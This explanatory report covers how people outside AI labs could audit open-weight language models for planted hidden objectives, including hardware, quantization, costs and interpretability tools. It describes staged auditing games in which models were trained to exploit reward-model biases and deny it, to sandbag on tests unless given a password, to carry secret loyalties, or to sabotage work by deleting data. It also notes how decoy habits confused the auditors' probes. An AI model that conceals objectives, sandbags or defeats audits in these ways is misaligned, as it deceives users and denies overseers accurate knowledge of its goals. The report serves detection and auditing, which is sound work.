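# Auditing open-weight AI models for hidden objectives outside AI labs: expertise, compute and tools

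## What a hidden-objective audit is and how staged audits have gone

In a hidden-objective audit, auditors search a language model for a goal or bias that someone trained into it and that the model does not disclose when asked. AI labs have practiced these audits on their own systems, mostly in exercises where one group plants a flaw and another looks for it. Many models are now open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, though usually without access to the training data. It is less clear whether people outside the labs could audit those models in the same way.

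Someone who downloads a free AI assistant and runs it at home to compare products might notice after some weeks that it favors one company a little too often. The cause could be chance, the web pages the model learned from, or deliberate training by the maker, for its own benefit or a client's. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) calls the deliberate kind a secret loyalty, in which the model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization and otherwise behaves like any assistant. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes models built with leanings of this sort for testing, among them one that subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

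An auditor can ask a model whether it has a hidden objective, but a developer willing to train in a preference can also train the model to deny it. An audit therefore needs better evidence than the model's answer.

### What there is to look at

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta used in many auditing experiments, each vector contains 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers. Each layer changes the vector, mostly by multiplying it by large tables of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the user types. The vectors the model computes along the way are called activations, and they vary with the text and the position in it.

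After the last layer the model computes one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ_u exp(ℓ_u)

Here ℓ_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

A customer who chats with a model over the internet normally sees only its output tokens. Someone who has the weights can record every activation and logit, change either during a run, and train the model further. But she can't find an objective such as "prefer this company" just by reading the weights, because the file holds 70 billion numbers that aren't labeled with what they do.

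Makers usually produce an assistant in two steps. They train a base model on a very large body of text, and then they fine-tune it, continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples that show the behavior they want. A preference can enter at either step, but fine-tuning is the cheap place to plant one, and a technique called LoRA makes it cheaper still. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W alone and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on:

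W′ = W + BA

If W measures 8,192 by 8,192, it holds about 67 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 64, B and A together hold about one million. Together, B and A are called a LoRA adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of their test behaviors with one rank-64 adapter, trained a second adapter to keep the model from confessing, and summed the two.

Auditors sort their methods by how much of this machinery they touch. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box method reads or changes the activations or the weights. Beyond plain questioning, three families of technique are the main candidates for an outsider:

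- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many thousands, each of which ideally matches one concept a person can recognize.
- Comparison with a trusted base, or model diffing, means running the same text through the suspect model and an earlier version that the auditor has reason to think clean, and studying what training changed.
- Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output.

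To test whether any of these works, researchers need a model with a flaw they already know, called a model organism by analogy with laboratory animals in biology. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for proxies that let researchers study future risks in controlled conditions where the truth is known. In an auditing game, a red team plants the flaw and a blue team looks for it without knowing the answer.

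### The 2025 Anthropic game

In March 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the game that most later ones imitate. The objective it planted involves the reward model, a second network that scores an assistant's answers in place of a human judge during part of training. Reward models have flaws, and an assistant can learn to exploit those flaws at the user's expense.

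Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such flaws. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists several comic ones, including one in which reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, however inappropriate, and another in which they favor putting the atomic number in parentheses after any chemical element. Other flaws would do harm in a real product, such as a bias against health answers that encourage the user to see a doctor. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) quotes that bias and describes a version of the model rebuilt on Llama 3.3 70B so that outsiders can practice on it.

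To plant the objective, the researchers first trained a version of Claude on synthetic documents that described the biases as research findings. They then used fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Concealment was consistent with the objective, because one of the invented biases held that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer that acknowledges flaws in the training process. The researchers left five biases out of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the model exploited those five too, it had learned something more general than the specific biases it was trained to exploit. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described the construction as a "multi-month, somewhat difficult project" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

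Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The reported effort was modest compared with the months spent building the model. Kocher and colleagues put it at tens of researcher-hours and stress that even this was not enough for every team to succeed. Samuel Marks, who helped lead the work, described teams spending "a few days" on such audits in comments to VentureBeat.

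Sparse autoencoders helped researchers expose the objective by identifying features that were active when the model was exploiting its biases, even on innocuous questions. Training had taught the model to conceal the objective when it wrote the assistant's side of a conversation, so researchers also had it write the user's next message, and some of those messages revealed the objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Anthropic's paper reported that 1.2 percent of samples revealed the objective with this method, and 11.4 percent did when the model completed a third-person passage about "the assistant". These rates are low, but sampling takes little compute, and an auditor who can recognize a revealing sample needs very few of them.

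For an outsider, the most important fact about the game is how Anthropic divided access. VentureBeat reported that the three winning teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data. The losing team had neither and could only send queries through an API, the interface through which outside programs reach a hosted model. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the data. No team was in the position of someone who downloads an open-weight model, who has the weights but not the training data.

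The limited evidence suggests that access to the training data mattered a great deal. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey from Google DeepMind, success in the game "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data". Anthropic's follow-up also suggests this. In July 2025 it had automated investigators, language models equipped with auditing tools, play the same game. A single investigator solved it 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42 percent. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the key tools for winning were interpretability tools, which examine the model's internals, and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning. An outsider can hope to replace the interpretability tools, but semantic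 search needs data that the model's maker has usually not released.

### Two later games, with opposite results

Three wins out of four is a small sample, and the auditors did badly in the next prominent game. Taylor and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, designed it around sandbagging, in which a model hides its real ability by scoring low on a test. Looking for a hidden ability is much the same work as looking for a hidden goal. The red team fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given them odd habits as decoys, such as switching languages or using many double negatives.

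The blue team, three or four people, had 160 person-hours, the models' weights and a weaker reference model that they knew to be benign. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models. White-box probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations for signs of deception, correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the decoy habits, and the team could not tell which readings to trust. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. The team ended with two of the five classified correctly, slightly worse than chance.

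Taylor and colleagues point out that one blue team and so few models are not enough to derive a detection rate. But the result is worrying, and outsiders should give it more weight than the reassuring 2025 game, because professionals with full access to the weights lost to a red team that was actively trying to fool them. The three false accusations also matter because someone who downloads an assistant can't be sure that it has a hidden objective, as the only model in the 2025 game did, and most of the models she might suspect presumably don't.

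The third game shows that an audit can be easy when the models aren't trained to evade it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one human researcher, who audits Anthropic's real releases, used them to sort all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, and the researcher caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

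The time spent on an audit evidently explains little about whether it succeeds, since two hours were enough against open sabotage but 240 person-hours were not enough against concealment with decoys. A maker who sells a hidden preference to a client would have every reason to conceal it, so a home user's audit would be closer to the harder case. But most companies that publish models are not trying to deceive their customers the way a red team tries to deceive auditors, and a model with an accidental bias has not been trained to deny it.

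### What the laboratories had, and who the outsiders are

Anthropic's teams had other advantages besides access to training data. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Anthropic had trained the teams' sparse autoencoder on the planted documents themselves, so it had already learned from text about the subject the auditors were looking for. A public autoencoder will not have had this preparation. The teams also had colleagues who study model internals professionally. Such people are scarce even at Anthropic, which calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. The teams had the computing power to generate thousands of test conversations or run many investigators in parallel. In a staged audit, someone can also tell a team whether it has identified the right objective, but no one will do this for an outsider.

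The people who might attempt an audit without these things are of three rather different kinds.

A hobbyist, such as the woman with the suspicious product comparisons, works alone, in her own time and with her own money. She can program and follow a tutorial, and she owns a gaming computer or rents a bigger machine by the hour. She has no colleague to warn her when a striking result is an artifact.

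The civil-society group is a non-profit, a newsroom or an advocacy organization with a small staff, a grant, and perhaps one employee who writes code. Its knowledge of its subject may help more than expected. In experiments by Lamerton and Roger, black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model served, and a group that has watched one government or industry for years may be able to make a good guess. The group also publishes what it finds, so a false accusation would harm it much more than it would harm a hobbyist.

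The small firm builds a product on an open-weight model and is responsible to its customers for what the product does. It employs several engineers, routinely rents computing power, and can assign someone to the problem for a few weeks, though probably not a specialist in model internals. It has a deadline for deciding whether to ship with this model or choose another.

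## What the auditor holds and the hardware it takes

All three kinds of outsider start from the page where the maker offers the model for download. Before spending money on hardware, an auditor should list what the maker has published there, because whole stages of the audit are impossible if certain items are missing.

| Item | What its absence rules out | What the auditor can still do |
|---|---|---|
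| Weights | Every white-box step, and any further training | Ask questions through someone else's service |
| A license that permits changes | Training the model further, sharing an altered copy | Run the model and read its activations |
| A base or earlier version | Comparison with a trusted base | Compare with a more distant relative |
| A tokenizer shared with that version | Comparing logits token by token | Compare the written answers |
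| Training data | Searching the data, tracing an output to real examples | Trace it to stand-in text that she collects |
| An existing sparse autoencoder | Reading features straight away | Train one, or use simpler readings of the activations |

Auditors easily overlook the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer treats a word as a single token and the other's cuts it into three, the models' scores refer to different vocabularies at different positions, so the auditor can't subtract one set from the other. She can check this in a minute by running the same page of text through both tokenizers.

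Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025, gives an auditor a fairly typical set of materials. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records an Apache 2.0 license, which allows almost any use, and published weights for both the assistant and its base model. It found no information on the pretraining or fine-tuning data. An auditor could compare the assistant with its base model but could not search the training text, a step that seems to have mattered a lot in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game.

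Mistral AI also released the model without support for Transformers, the programming library on which many research tools depend. The company wrote in the model card, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, that it had no time to add this support, and recommended vLLM instead, a program built to serve answers quickly. Anyone who wanted activations in the first weeks had to adapt the software themselves or wait for a volunteer to do it.

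A license can allow an audit but limit how the auditor shares the model. Mistral Large 4, the company's 2026 model, has a modified MIT license. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, users may train the model further and use it commercially, but they need a separate license from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. A civil-society group could therefore audit the model on a rented machine. It would need the separate license before putting up a public page where readers could try the suspicious prompts.

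### Fitting the model into memory

To run at full speed, a model's weights must fit in the memory of the graphics cards (GPUs) that do the computing. The space they take is a simple product:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Rounding them to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but loses some accuracy.

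| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 238 GB | 119 GB | 60 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 1,350 GB | 675 GB | 338 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 GB of memory, and the newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB. A hobbyist can load a 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits on the 4090 or at 16 bits on the 5090. Among data-center cards, the H100 has 80 GB and the H200 has 141 GB. Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits needs two H100s, which leaves 20 GB free across the pair.

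The auditor also needs GPU memory beyond what the weights take up. As a model processes text, it stores some intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. In Llama 3.3 70B, these take about a third of a megabyte per token, or 2.6 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Partly for this reason, published configurations have more memory than the table suggests. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* recommends two H200s for a model whose 8-bit weights would barely fit on one, and Mistral serves the 8-bit Large 3 on eight H200s, although five could hold the weights.

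Further training takes more memory. Full fine-tuning with the usual training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 TB for a 70-billion-parameter model. Training a LoRA adapter needs far less because only the adapter's parameters need that overhead. A rank-64 adapter on all the main matrices of Llama 3.3 70B has about 0.83 billion parameters, so training it takes about 13 GB on top of the memory for the model's weights, plus working space.

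Recorded activations take up a lot of disk space. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 KB at two bytes each. A million tokens of text therefore take up 16 GB for one layer and 1.3 TB for all 80, so an auditor should save activations from only a few layers.

Mistral Large 4 is close to the upper limit of what a single server can hold. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, according to the technical documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). The model card lists about 52 billion active parameters, according to news.at. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 specialized sub-networks (experts). Each token passes through only four of them, plus one that all tokens share.

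An auditor has to load all the weights, not just the 49 billion active parameters, because different tokens go to different experts. If experts were chosen at random, a passage of 100 tokens would use about 96 percent of those in a layer. At 8 bits the weights take 1,050 GB, and eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves less than 10 GB per card for everything else. At 16 bits the model needs two servers with eight H200s each.

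An auditor whose GPUs have too little memory for a model has one slow alternative, which is to keep the weights on a solid-state drive and load them one layer at a time, running a large batch of text through each layer before loading the next. At 7 GB a second, a good speed for a home computer, one pass through Llama 3.3 70B takes 20 seconds. That is too slow for conversation, because every new token needs another pass, but it is practical for recording activations on a fixed set of passages, because one pass can process thousands of tokens.

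Most outsiders will not need to go that far. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3* reports that Mistral's small models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each come in base and assistant versions. A hobbyist who runs an assistant at home is probably already using a model of about that size, and can compare the two versions on the same machine by running them one at a time.

### What rounding does to activations

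Engineers call the rounding of weights quantization. In its simplest form, the software chooses a step size s for a block of weights and stores each weight w as a whole number of steps:

ŵ = s × round(w / s)

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, where a step is the gap between adjacent values. Eight bits allow 256 different values and four bits only 16, so over the same range the 4-bit steps are 17 times as wide. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, limits the error by giving each group of 16 weights its own scale. Storing the scales brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight.

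Makers test how quantization affects a model's answers. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* reports that the 4-bit version of Large 3 performed worse on texts longer than 64,000 tokens and slightly worse on image tests. For fine-tuning, the company recommends the 8-bit version as "more precise" in some situations. A quantized model may well match the original closely on ordinary questions of typical length.

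Good answers don't guarantee faithful activations, though, and a white-box audit depends on the activations. If rounding changes a weight matrix W by a small error E, the layer computes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex

and the unwanted vector Ex travels on into the next layer, which adds an error of its own. A strong signal should survive this. A weak one may not, for instance a sparse autoencoder feature that is barely active in the original model and falls just below its threshold in the rounded one.

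Rounding to 4 bits is riskier when the auditor compares the suspect model with a base version. A LoRA adapter usually changes each weight by much less than one 4-bit step. If she rounds both models, most weights come out identical and a few differ by a whole step, so she sees only a noisy version of what training changed. If she rounds only the suspect model, the difference she measures also includes its rounding error, which could be larger than the effect of the planted behavior.

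She should therefore run both models at 16 bits if she can, and otherwise quantize both with the same software and settings. She may have to do the quantizing herself, because a table from NVIDIA lists the small Mistral assistants in 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats but their base versions only at 16 bits.

Some formats round the activations as well. *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B NVFP4*, a compressed version that a user uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stores the main layers' weights in 4 bits and also rounds the activations that enter each multiplication to 4 bits. It is meant for Nvidia's recent Blackwell cards, which can multiply 4-bit numbers directly. On older cards such as the H100, vLLM switches to a different routine for 4-bit models, as vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* explains, and that routine rounds only the weights. The same file can give different activations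 on different cards, so an auditor who wants others to reproduce her result should record which card and software she used.

The auditor can test the effect of quantization directly with little compute. She can run a few hundred passages through the 16-bit and quantized models, loading them layer by layer from disk if necessary, and measure how far the activations differ at the layer she plans to read. If a suspicious signal appears only in the quantized model, she should first suspect that rounding caused it.

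### Computing time

For each token it processes, a model uses each active weight in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, in which the model just reads text, therefore takes about two operations per parameter per token. Training, and some methods of tracing an output to its causes, also need gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the result. Computing them takes about twice as much work again:

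forward pass: 2 × parameters × tokens

with gradients: 6 × parameters × tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but it is close enough for short passages.

An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits. Real programs do worse, and a reasonable assumption for competent software is 4 × 10¹⁴. A beginner's script could easily be several times slower. At the assumed speed, one card-hour provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is enough for the following amounts of text:

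| Model | Tokens per card-hour, forward pass | Tokens per card-hour, with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 51 million | 17 million |
| 70 billion parameters | 10 million | 3.4 million |
| Mistral Large 4 (49 billion active) | 15 million | 5 million |

Large 4 needs fifteen times as much memory as Llama 3.3 70B at the same precision, but less arithmetic per token. An auditor has to rent eight GPUs because the weights won't fit on fewer, so she has far more computing speed than she can use.

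Running a million tokens, several novels' worth of text, through a 70-billion-parameter suspect model and its base takes 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 12 minutes of computing on one card. Most of the bill for such a session will come from the hours when the cards sit loaded but idle while the auditor reads results and fixes her code. Training a sparse autoencoder from scratch takes much more computation because it requires far more text.

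A model writes text more slowly than it reads it. To produce each new token, the GPUs must fetch all the weights from memory again, which takes at least 21 milliseconds on two H100s holding Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits. This limits a single conversation to about 48 tokens a second, and at that rate a million tokens would take almost six hours. Running dozens of conversations at once produces tokens faster overall, because the conversations can share each fetch of the weights.

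### Renting, owning and sharing

Rental prices vary widely even for the same card in the same month. In mid-October 2026, the H100 averaged $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius, a large cloud company, had just raised its on-demand price for the H100 to $4.50, with the H200 at $5.40 and the newer B200 and B300 at $8.50 and $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. For someone renting for an afternoon, the advertised prices are the better guide.

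At the Nebius prices, two H100s for Llama 3.3 70B cost $9.00 an hour, and eight H200s for Mistral Large 4 cost $43.20 an hour. Forgetting to turn off the larger machine over a weekend would cost about $2,000, and a beginner is more likely to do that than to run into a problem with the mathematics.

GPU rents are also unstable. Between January and autumn, they rose 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent for the H200, according to data from the price-tracking company Ornn cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Earlier in the year, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* had used Ornn's data to report a 63 percent rise for the H100 in a single month. Rents can also fall. The B300 dropped from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour in November after new American export rules left Asian data centers with spare capacity, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres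 sound out US clients to replace China demand*. A group that applies for a grant in spring and does its audit in autumn needs a wide margin for price changes in its proposed budget.

Providers also sell interruptible capacity, which they can take back at short notice and normally sell at a discount. It suits much of an audit because a program that records activations can save its progress and continue later. S&P Global Energy began publishing separate daily prices for interruptible capacity in December 2026.

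Owning data-center hardware makes no sense for any of the three outsiders. A server with eight B300s costs $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to South China Morning Post figures repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). At $7.19 per card per hour, the same money would rent eight B300s around the clock for about 1.5 to 2.4 years, and an owner would also have to pay for electricity and cooling.

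Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 gaming card at $1,599 in 2022 and the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in 2025, though shops have often charged much more. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, lists 4090 rental at 1.92 yuan an hour, roughly 26 US cents. At that rate, the card's launch price would cover about 6,000 hours. Few hobbyists would buy one just for an audit, but a hobbyist who already has one for games can run it overnight for the price of the electricity and make mistakes without paying for extra rental time.

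The same report gives a price of 1.2 yuan an hour for a 4090 at a Chinese university. SMM warns against comparing the two prices directly because universities subsidize their machines, but an outsider with a friend in a computer science department could still benefit from the subsidy.

With a shared research service, an auditor doesn't need to own or rent GPUs. The best known is the National Deep Inference Fabric, led by researchers at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation. It keeps large open models loaded on its own GPUs. A user writes an experiment on her laptop, such as "record layer 40 on these passages" or "change this activation and continue", and the service runs it and returns the numbers. Many users share one copy of the weights, so no single user bears the full cost of idle hours.

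The main limitation for an auditor is the choice of models. The service must have loaded the suspect model and, for a comparison, its base model. A famous model has a fair chance of being available, but an obscure fine-tuned version that a small firm is thinking of shipping probably isn't. The operators can also see what the auditor runs, which may matter to a newsroom with an unpublished story. A service may also have to settle the license with the maker before it can host a model like Mistral Large 4 for others.

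### Why a chat service is no substitute

Many open-weight models are also available through a commercial API, where the customer pays by the token and needs no hardware. Mistral charged $7.50 per million output tokens for its Medium 3.5 model, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*. An auditor can try a few hundred questions this way for a few dollars, which is sensible before renting hardware.

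Running her own copy can be cheaper for sustained use. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimates that running open models on rented cards costs between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens if the cards are always busy. An auditor's cards rarely are, so she will pay more. She also can't estimate token prices from GPU rents, or the reverse, because Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) reported that the two moved in opposite directions during 2026.

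An auditor using a chat service gets only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few top-ranked tokens, however much she pays, so she can't use any white-box method. Some services let customers fine-tune a model but keep the resulting weights. The provider may also add hidden instructions, filter the answers or replace the model overnight, so she may be unable to reproduce a strange answer the next day.

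An auditor who holds the weights can't assume her findings apply to the hosted version, which may differ from the file she downloaded. Mistral gives selected partners a specialized variant of Large 4, news.at reports, and an audit of the public file would not cover it. A small firm is in a better position because it can audit the exact file it intends to ship, at the precision its customers will use.

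## Open-source software and the skills it replaces

An auditor who has loaded a model's weights still needs software to access its activations. When Neel Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do research on his own, he found good free software for running and training language models but very little for examining their internals, so he wrote TransformerLens, a library for recording and changing activations. In its documentation, he recalls being "extremely frustrated" by the tools he had. Other free libraries have appeared since, and together with TransformerLens they now provide most of the code needed for a white-box audit.

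### Reading and editing activations

Nearly all open-weight models can run in PyTorch, a free programming library for neural networks. PyTorch lets a programmer attach a function, called a hook, to any part of a model. Whenever that part finishes its computation, PyTorch passes the result to the hook, which can save or replace it. A hook takes only a few lines of code, but the programmer has to know the part's name in that model, the shape of its output, and when to detach the hook. If she forgets to detach a hook that edits a layer, the edit affects every later run, including the ones she meant as unedited controls.

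nnsight takes over this bookkeeping. The team behind the National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared research service at Northeastern University, develops it. The auditor opens a block of code for a piece of text and refers to any layer's output inside it as if the model had already computed it. She can save the output, overwrite it or ask for gradients. According to its documentation, nnsight works with any PyTorch model, and the setting `remote=True` sends the same code to the shared service. The team released version 0.8.4 in November 2026.

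Layer names still differ between model families. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps its layers under `transformer.h` and Llama keeps them under `model.layers`, so a script written for one fails on the other. Clément Dumas wrote nnterp, an add-on to nnsight, to give the layers the same names in every family.

TransformerLens gives the parts of different models uniform names. Its developers used to do this by rewriting each new architecture inside the library, so new models arrived late, and any departure from the maker's code could introduce a bug. Version 3.0 keeps the maker's code and wraps it in an adapter that translates the names. Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that coverage rose from roughly two dozen model families at the release of version 2.0 to 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. An adapter covers an architecture, so an obscure fine-tuned version of Llama should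 load as easily as the original. But the new loader was released without the old one's settings for splitting a model across several GPUs, so nnsight is a better starting point for an auditor running Llama 3.3 70B on two H100s.

### Autoencoders and labels

SAELens loads published sparse autoencoders and trains new ones. It accepts activations from any source, so the auditor can record them with hooks, nnsight or TransformerLens. Its documentation includes tutorials that run on Google's computers through a web browser.

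An autoencoder's features are just numbers, and Neuronpedia is a free website that helps users work out what they might mean. Each feature has a page with an automatically written label, passages where the feature was active, and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The page for one Llama 3.3 70B feature lists "trillion", "illions" and "large" among the tokens it makes more likely, so the feature probably relates to large quantities. It is active on 0.105 percent of tokens, or about one in 950.

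Neuronpedia can also run some models. In November 2025 it added Llama 3.3 70B, its largest model up to then, with an autoencoder from Goodfire. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes a single request that returns the most active features for a prompt, with a limit of four prompts of 256 tokens each. This is a good way to practice without a GPU, but it can't replace an audit because the site runs its own copy of Meta's model, not the one the auditor suspects. She has to compute the suspect model's features herself and can use the site only to look them up.

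### One sentence, one layer, ten features

The following script does this for Gemma 2 2B, a small base model from Google that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. It records the output of one layer on one sentence, encodes it with a published autoencoder and prints the ten most active features.

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel
from sae_lens import SAE

model = TransformersModel("google/gemma-2-2b", dispatch=True)

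with model.trace("If you want a reliable phone, you should buy"):
    acts = model.model.layers[12].output.save()

sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
                          "layer_12/width_16k/canonical")

features = sae.encode(acts.float())
strength, ids = features[0, 1:].max(dim=0).values.topk(10)
print(ids.tolist(), strength.tolist())
```

For each token, the layer's output x is a vector of 2,304 numbers. The call to `encode` turns it into 16,384 feature strengths:

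z = W x + b

f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, otherwise 0

Here W and b are the autoencoder's trained weights, and θ_i is a threshold for feature i. Most features fall below their thresholds, which leaves roughly a hundred active on a typical token. The next line of the script takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the sentence and keeps the top ten.

A beginner could copy this script without noticing two decisions in it. The layer number has to match the layer on which Google trained the autoencoder, and the count starts from zero, so `layers[12]` is the thirteenth layer. The `1:` skips the first token, a special marker that Gemma's tokenizer puts before every text. Activations there are far larger than elsewhere and would fill the list with features unrelated to phones.

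| Step | What the auditor does now | What it took before |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model | One call, after accepting Google's terms | In TransformerLens, a rewrite of each new architecture |
| Capture a layer | Two lines | A hand-written hook and a search for the layer's name |
| Get an autoencoder | One call, if someone has published one | Training one |
| Encode | One call | A few lines of matrix arithmetic |
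| Find out what a feature means | A web page, if the site covers that autoencoder | Reading hundreds of passages that activate it |

The software in the first and third rows saved the most labor. Encoding was never difficult, and a competent programmer could always write a hook in an afternoon.

Maintainers' accounts suggest that auditing tools have become easier to use. Bryce Meyer, the lead developer of TransformerLens, wrote on Manifund, a site where donors fund small projects, that version 3, then in beta, could in theory load almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 for version 2. Nanda says that the field is easy to enter and that many open problems need only a small model and a free online notebook. The TransformerLens documentation also points newcomers to ARENA, a course by Callum McDougall with exercises and solutions. This is encouraging, but the number of supported models doesn't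 measure how many newcomers can carry out a sound audit or how long they take to learn.

Downloads are a poor substitute for such a measure. A package index listed 18,241 weekly downloads of SAELens (depscope's *sae-lens*) and 19,350 of TransformerLens (depscope's *transformer-lens*). Installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens, which may account for most of the second figure. Automated systems that reinstall packages every day inflate both figures.

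### Models too big for one machine

Very large models need different software because the standard ways of running a model for research are too slow or can't spread it over enough GPUs. Fast programs such as vLLM pack tokens from unrelated requests into one batch, cut long documents into pieces and divide each layer's arithmetic among several GPUs. This speeds up the work but makes activations harder to collect, and anyone who saves them has to work out afterwards which text each one came from.

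Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company's engineers solved this for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They modified SGLang, a program similar to vLLM, to copy activations out of GPU memory without delaying the model. They then wrote a second program to regroup the activations by document. The resulting system, which few hobbyists could have built, processed 14,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight GPUs.

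The UK AI Security Institute has released a free plugin that does the same sorting inside vLLM. *vLLM-Lens* reports that the plugin ran three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, over 371 conversations in under four and a half minutes. The job used 16 H100s. At the Nebius price of $72 an hour for all 16, the run itself would cost about $5, and loading the model and debugging the script would cost more.

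The plugin reads and changes only the residual stream, the vector that passes from one layer to the next, which is enough for most autoencoders and for comparing activations between two models. For smaller models, its advantage is speed. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 8 times as fast as plain hooks, 11 times as fast as nnsight running on vLLM and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. Its developers ran these tests on the computer cluster they had tuned it for, and they expected a coming version of nnsight to close the gap on a single GPU. An auditor will notice the difference in speed when processing millions of tokens, but not when running a few hundred prompts.

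Neuronpedia released a rival, interp-engine, in August 2026. It gives access to 34 standard points inside each layer structure and includes a calculator that picks a suitable GPU for a given model. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that the tool runs DeepSeek V4 Flash, a recent Chinese model, at more than 40 times the throughput of the ordinary Transformers library.

Outsiders still have to wait for other people to make tools work with a new model, such as Mistral Large 4. Hugging Face added it to Transformers on October 29, 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). From then on, plain hooks and nnsight could in principle access its activations on a machine with enough memory. TransformerLens needs an adapter for each architecture, and Neuronpedia can label a model's features only after someone has trained an autoencoder for it.

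| Library | Job | Latest release found | Upkeep | Trillion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Read and edit activations | 3.1.0 (2026) | Jonah Larson and Bryce Meyer, small grants | Impractical without multi-GPU loading |
| nnsight | Read and edit activations | 0.8.4 (November 2026) | Northeastern University team | Possible if PyTorch can load the model |
| vLLM-Lens | Read and edit the residual stream | 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Yes, tested on Kimi K2.5 |
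| interp-engine | Read and edit activations | Version 1 (August 2026) | Neuronpedia | Depends on the model and the GPUs |
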